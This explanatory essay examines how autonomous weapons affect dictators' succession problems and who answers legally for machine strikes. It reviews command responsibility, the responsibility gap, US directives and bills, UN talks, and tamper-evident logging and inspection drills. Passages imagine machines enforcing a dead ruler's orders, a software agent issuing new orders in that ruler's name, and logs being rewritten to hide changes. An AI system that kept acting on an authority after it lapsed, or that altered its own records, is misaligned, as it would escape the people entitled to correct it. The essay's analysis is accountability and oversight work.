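Autocrats have reason to leave the succession unclear, because an heir gains from the ruler's death and may build up a following. The political scientist John Herz described this danger in 1952, and it became known as the crown-prince problem. But if there is no heir, supporters expect a struggle when the ruler dies, and have less reason to stay loyal as the ruler ages. Gordon Tullock, an economist, argued in 1987 that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, makes an heir less dangerous because a son is young enough to wait.

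Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted monarchs as deposed if domestic enemies murdered them or forced them to abdicate, or if they died in a civil war.

| | Eldest son inherits | Elite elects the monarch | Eldest brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
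| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

The difference is even larger per year of rule, with about 0.7 depositions for every 100 years under primogeniture, 4.0 under election and 6.3 where brothers inherited.

These raw figures probably exaggerate the benefit of primogeniture, which spread while Europe was becoming safer for rulers in general. Kokkonen and Sundell still found a substantially lower risk under primogeniture after allowing for changes over time and other factors such as parliaments. They also counted a succession law only once it had produced a successor who survived a year on the throne, which keeps attempts at primogeniture that failed immediately out of the primogeniture figures. The pattern nevertheless fits Tullock's argument, since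 depositions were most common where successors were closest in age to the monarch.

Successions also substantially raised the risk of civil war, according to the abstract of a later study by the same researchers, which Opalo (2020) quotes in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*. The researchers used monarchs' natural deaths, which makes it less likely that growing unrest caused the successions.

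Most authoritarian rulers today avoid grooming a successor, according to OUPblog, and many dictatorships do not outlive their first leader. Elections avoid much of this problem because rivals know when they can next compete for power peacefully.

### Would obedient machines make succession safer?

A ruler with obedient machines could name an heir at less risk. The machines would not follow the heir's orders until custodians certified the ruler's death, even if the heir had won over many generals. They also would not desert an ageing ruler, as human officers might if they were worried about their place under the next one.

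If custodians transferred a fleet to a ruler's heir by signing a certificate, a coup would be harder but murder more tempting. A prince who killed his father still had to persuade the army to accept him, whereas an heir to a fleet would control all of it once the certificate was signed. Custodians could refuse to sign until someone independent had investigated the death, but few autocrats would tolerate custodians that independent, because they would be a rival centre of power. Replacing soldiers with machines also would not make a 50-year-old heir any more willing to wait for a 60-year-old ruler to die.

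Making the ruler safer could also be bad for everyone else. Kokkonen and Sundell cite Milan Svolik's research on how authoritarian leaders left office between 1946 and 2008. Most left by unconstitutional means, and members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of those departures, and therefore more than a third of all departures. Machines loyal only to the ruler could block many of these removals by insiders. That would leave fewer ways to remove a terrible ruler, though it would not always be a loss, since many coups replace one dictator with another.

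The opposite worry is that machines could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler dies. A ruler might order them to protect a chosen heir or keep a particular party out of the legislature permanently. The empires of Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan broke up in struggles between generals or grandsons, whatever their founders had wanted. After a ruler dies, soldiers soon start to think about who will pay and promote them next, but machines would have no such reason to change sides.

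Today's drones could probably enforce a dead ruler's orders for only days or weeks, because the people who maintain them can stop. Fixed orders also go out of date. If the orders ban a political party and its members form a new one, somebody has to decide whether the ban still applies, and that person becomes the real ruler. Both limits would weaken if machines could maintain one another and a software agent trained on the dead ruler's opinions could issue new orders in the ruler's name. That is speculative, but with machines that exist now, a dying ruler's last order could do great harm within hours.

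The best protection is for every order to lapse when the top authority changes, except defensive tasks and any others that the successor or caretaker adopts. This extends the rule that advance authority should end with the term of the person who gave it. A lawful successor should be able to cancel any standing order to the machines, even one its author called permanent, just as later legislatures can repeal laws. An inspector can test this in an exercise by appointing a fictional successor, having that person cancel all the old leader's orders, and counting the machines that still follow them.

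## Holding people answerable for what the machines do

A successor who cancels the old leader's orders cannot undo the harm the machines did under them. If one of the 1,000 machines kills a family in a car, investigators have to establish who gave the order, who could have stopped it, and whether any of those people did wrong. Criminal courts, disciplinary boards and claims against the state apply different tests, so the state may owe compensation for a strike even if nobody is guilty of a crime.

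### Command responsibility

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they never ordered. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a military commander is liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander:

- had effective control over them, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish their crimes
- knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known
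- failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, punish them or report them to the authorities

The test is more lenient for civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A court may still treat a president who actually runs the forces as a military commander.

The United States and Russia have not joined the ICC, but the doctrine of command responsibility is older than the court. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although his lawyers argued that American attacks had cut him off from many of those troops. But in 2018 the ICC's appeals judges voted three to two to acquit Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central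 African Republic. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty he faced in investigating troops in another country.

A commander who has lost contact with 200 machines would have a reasonable defence under the standard in the Bemba case, but almost none under the one in the Yamashita case. But a commander who approved the machines' lost-contact plan beforehand cannot blame the lost contact for anything the plan allowed.

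The doctrine also requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no intent. If an operator deliberately sends a drone to attack a school, a commander who ignored earlier reports about that operator may be liable. If the drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, there may be no crime, because the war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness.

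Human crews already benefit from this rule. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none of them, because it concluded that they had not known the building was a hospital.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think autonomous machines create a deeper problem than missing intent. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias reasoned that people answer for a machine because they can control it and foresee what it will do. A machine that keeps learning in use may follow rules that neither its maker nor its operator wrote or could predict. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be blamed fairly, so society must either give it up or accept harm for which nobody answers.

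Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a death caused by an autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine would sometimes choose the wrong target, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

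The usual reply is that the commander answers for the decision to deploy. Suppose tests show that 2% of the machines' attacks hit the wrong target. Over 200 attacks, the commander should expect about four mistakes, and the chance of at least one is 98%. The commander can foresee that some attacks will go wrong, though not which ones, and decides whether the campaign is worth that harm.

This reply works well for errors that tests have measured, but less well for failures that no reasonable test would have revealed, where blaming a careful commander would be unfair. The same is true of an artillery shell with a hidden defect, though, and few people want to ban artillery for that reason. Sparrow's argument is strongest against machines that choose their own targets over long periods, and much weaker against a drone that has ten minutes to attack a tank an operator has picked.

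States answer for their forces whether or not any individual is guilty. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and owes compensation, where the case demands it, for breaking the laws of war. It cannot avoid that responsibility by saying that software chose the target. But victims may struggle to collect, since states usually have immunity in one another's courts. Taxpayers rather than the guilty person pay any compensation, and after a coup the wrongdoer may be running the state.

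Much of the supposed gap is therefore a lack of evidence or of suitable offences. Better records would help provide the evidence, and making it a crime to recklessly deploy a dangerous weapon would help address the lack of offences.

### When the nearest operator takes the blame

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator protects the technology and its makers by absorbing blame that would otherwise reach them. Elish's cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which early accounts stressed the operators' errors even though they had received misleading information in the control room.

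In March 2018 a self-driving test car owned by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator had been looking at a phone, but the software had also repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

An operator who has 20 requests waiting and is prone to automation bias is in a similar position. Requiring a human to approve every attack may then do more to provide someone to blame than to prevent mistakes. Before blaming the operator, investigators should check whether the operator had enough time, clear enough information and a working way to stop the attack. If any of these was missing, they should also investigate whoever decided that the operator could do without it.

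The inquiry into the Nogales drone crash is a good example of holding people answerable, because it examined the agency's supervision and the design of the controls as well as the pilot's mistakes.

### US policy while the directive is rewritten

The Pentagon's current position is that responsibility for using AI lawfully "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software, an official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official also said that under Directive 3000.09 a human had always been in the loop, although the directive does not require this. The false belief that a human approves every attack makes it easier to blame operators for attacks they had no chance to approve.

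The 2023 revision of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. It names no single person who answers for a particular strike. It also does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023).

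Outsiders cannot easily check how the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss whether any particular weapon had gone through the senior review. Congress has since required by law that the defence secretary give notice of waivers (U.S. Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*).

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive, and that period ended in early September 2026. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, though one may exist. Congress's defence committees may know more, because the defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify them within 30 days of any change.

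The White House memorandum makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but the clause that does so is about civil liberties, such as freedom from unlawful surveillance. The memorandum creates no right that a victim could enforce in court.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned the 90-day deadline in a letter to Hegseth that DefenseScoop (2026) obtained. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also pointed out that an accident could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to US forces, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. A good record might show the host country that the enemy had interfered.

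### The bills of 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules into the annual defence bill in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, they would require autonomous weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to make it possible
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

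The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could matter for command responsibility. If the repository showed that the same software had mistaken three ambulances for military trucks, a commander who used that software unchanged could hardly claim to have had no warning. But officers may stop reporting near misses if reports can become evidence against someone. US civil aviation reduces this problem by largely protecting people from penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional violations. An army could do the same for near misses, as long as the protection did not cover deaths or deliberate acts.

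Much of the text came from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also drew on Senator Mark Kelly's proposal to keep humans in authority over lethal force, described in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The committee did not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it would require. It relied on the Pentagon's operational test office to check the weapons, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

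The House committee's text would extend the directive to an earlier stage, when AI helps plan operations, develop targets or recommend attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would fill an important gap, because a mistake may occur long before an operator sees a target. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. An inquiry into such a strike has to cover whoever was supposed to keep the data current.

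Senator Schiff's HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill, goes furthest in naming who is accountable. It would make a "designated commander" accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed. This commander would be the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command who has "operational or administrative command authority" over the weapon, and would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force.

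This would make it harder to blame a junior operator for everything, but the definition has several problems:

- A regional commander may have operational authority over a drone while the head of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command has administrative authority over it. If both are four-star officers, it is unclear which one is designated.
- An officer that senior cannot personally judge every attack, so the name could become a formality.
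- The president and the defence secretary are not commissioned officers, so the bill would designate somebody below the people most able to misuse the whole fleet.

For each attack, the bill should name the officer who set the limits, the person who approved the target, and any civilian who ordered the attack. Its drafters should also fix a clause that requires the designated commander's review before a weapon takes "actions contravening applicable law". They presumably meant this as a safeguard, but it could suggest that a commander may approve an unlawful attack.

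It is unclear how much of this will become law. The U.S. House Armed Services Committee released the final defence bill on 8 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The procurement and research titles of the House text include sections on autonomy for unmanned boats and on drone-based reconnaissance units, but none on human judgement, strike records or an incident repository. Those provisions could be in another title, but the Senate committee's rules may not have survived.

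### The talks at the United Nations

International rules are further behind. Member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a week of talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026 by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Their proposals may be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to start negotiating rules against machines that kill without human control or accountability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

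ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement. Even if each member had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, at least one would object about 72% of the time. In practice, objections are more predictable because they come mainly from countries developing these weapons.

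The members endorsed a set of principles in 2019, one of which is that humans must remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principles are not binding and do not specify which human is responsible or what evidence a state must keep. The US bills would bind only US forces, but they are much more specific on both points.

### What the record has to contain

To trace an attack, investigators need six kinds of entry:

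- **The order:** its exact text, purpose, number and expiry time.
- **The signer:** the named person, the key and control station that person used, and the epoch number.
- **The delegation:** every grant from the top authority down to the machine, in the version that was in force at the time.
- **The machine's data:** its position, software version and autonomy setting, the pictures it used, and what it took the target to be.
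- **Human actions:** what each person saw and did, how long they took, and which warnings they dismissed or settings they changed.
- **Refusals:** any refusal by a machine or a person, the reason for it, and who reviewed or overrode it.

The HALO Act would require records of target data, decision logic, operators' actions and the designated commander's name. It would not specifically require records of refusals or of the chain through which authority was granted, though these records matter most for judging people above the operator.

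"Decision logic" is also hard to record. A modern image-recognition program may make millions of calculations that no investigator could read, and an explanation it generates afterwards may not reflect what caused its decision. Keeping the exact software and sensor data is more useful, because engineers can then rerun the decision and change one detail at a time, such as the brightness of the image, to find out what led the program to its answer.

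Drones that destroy themselves in an attack also destroy any record they carry. They should send their last pictures to a control station or a neighbouring machine before impact. If jamming prevents this, the only picture left may be the operator's copy of the one showing the approved target.

### Tracing one strike

Suppose a drone destroys a bulldozer at 2.20 pm, killing two villagers who were clearing a road. The drone's operator had approved six supposed tanks as targets, and the lead machine had assigned one of them to this drone. Investigators work back through the four grants of authority.

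| Link | What the full record shows | What a missing entry would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Lead machine to drone | The drone's last picture matches the target it was assigned | Without the picture, investigators cannot tell whether the drone hit the wrong vehicle or somebody had chosen the wrong target |
| Operator to lead machine | The operator approved a blurred image labelled "tank" in four seconds, with 14 other requests waiting | Without the image and the queue, the operator seems to have approved an obvious bulldozer |
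| Commander to operator | That morning two other drones refused to attack bulldozers, and the commander responded by lowering the certainty required from 95% to 80% | Without the refusals, nobody learns that the commander had a warning |
| Top authority to commander | The original grant required at least 90% certainty, but a replacement signed two days earlier removed that minimum | Without the replacement, the commander seems to have broken a limit that no longer applied |

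An inquiry that had only the first two links would probably look no further than the operator. The full record suggests that the commander made the worst decision, by treating two correct refusals as a nuisance, and that the top authority had removed the limit that would have prevented it. The operator may deserve some blame for haste, but whoever assigned that operator so many machines deserves some too.

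A war-crimes prosecution would probably still fail, because nobody intended to kill civilians. The state could discipline the commander, compensate the families and restore the minimum. If the commander kept the 80% setting and another bulldozer was hit a week later, the evidence of recklessness would be much stronger.

### Who should keep the logs

No one whom the logs might incriminate should be able to alter them, so the operator, the commander, the top authority and the supplier should not hold the only copy. One copy should stay with the forces, who need it for their work, and another should go to an inspector whom the head of state cannot dismiss. The HALO Act would make weapons auditable by cleared Pentagon staff, which would help with everyday faults but offer little protection if the Pentagon's leaders were under suspicion.

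Armies will object that copies of the log held outside the military could reveal their targets and tactics. A court can help protect the log from tampering without seeing it, by keeping only a digital fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the log. Changing even one character of the log changes the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the log from the fingerprint.

If each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one, altering entry 500 breaks the match with entry 501. Somebody who controls the whole log could recompute every later entry to hide the change, so the log should send its latest fingerprint to the court every minute. If anyone then rewrites an older entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprints the court holds. Numbering the entries reveals deletions, and a missing fingerprint shows that somebody has stopped the log or the link has failed.

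These methods detect changes, but they cannot show that an entry was true when somebody made it. They also miss orders given outside the system. In Seoul, the alleged order to drag out legislators went down the chain of command by phone, and the inquiry depended on officers willing to testify. If machines accept only signed orders, at least the last step is recorded, and whoever signs it has a good reason to record who told them to do it.

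### Drills for an inspector

An inspector can test most of this without waiting for a death:

1. Pick a past attack at random and give the staff two hours to identify everyone who authorised it, using only the logs. If they have to phone people to fill gaps, the record is incomplete.
2. Ask a separate team to alter one entry and delete another in a copy of the log, then see whether the staff who check it find both.
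3. With weapons locked, send an order that exceeds the operator's grant. The machines should refuse it, and the refusal should reach the outside reviewer even if the commander tries to dismiss it.
4. Take one machine's memory away, as if the machine had been destroyed, and test whether the other records are enough to reconstruct what it did.
5. Phone a designated commander without warning and ask which machines they answer for at that moment, and what those machines may attack. A commander who cannot answer is accountable only on paper.

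The first drill needs repeating, because a small sample can easily miss rare gaps. If 2% of attacks have incomplete records, an inspector has to check about 150 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspector, not the commander, should choose the sample, and should include attacks that the machines refused or that somebody called off.
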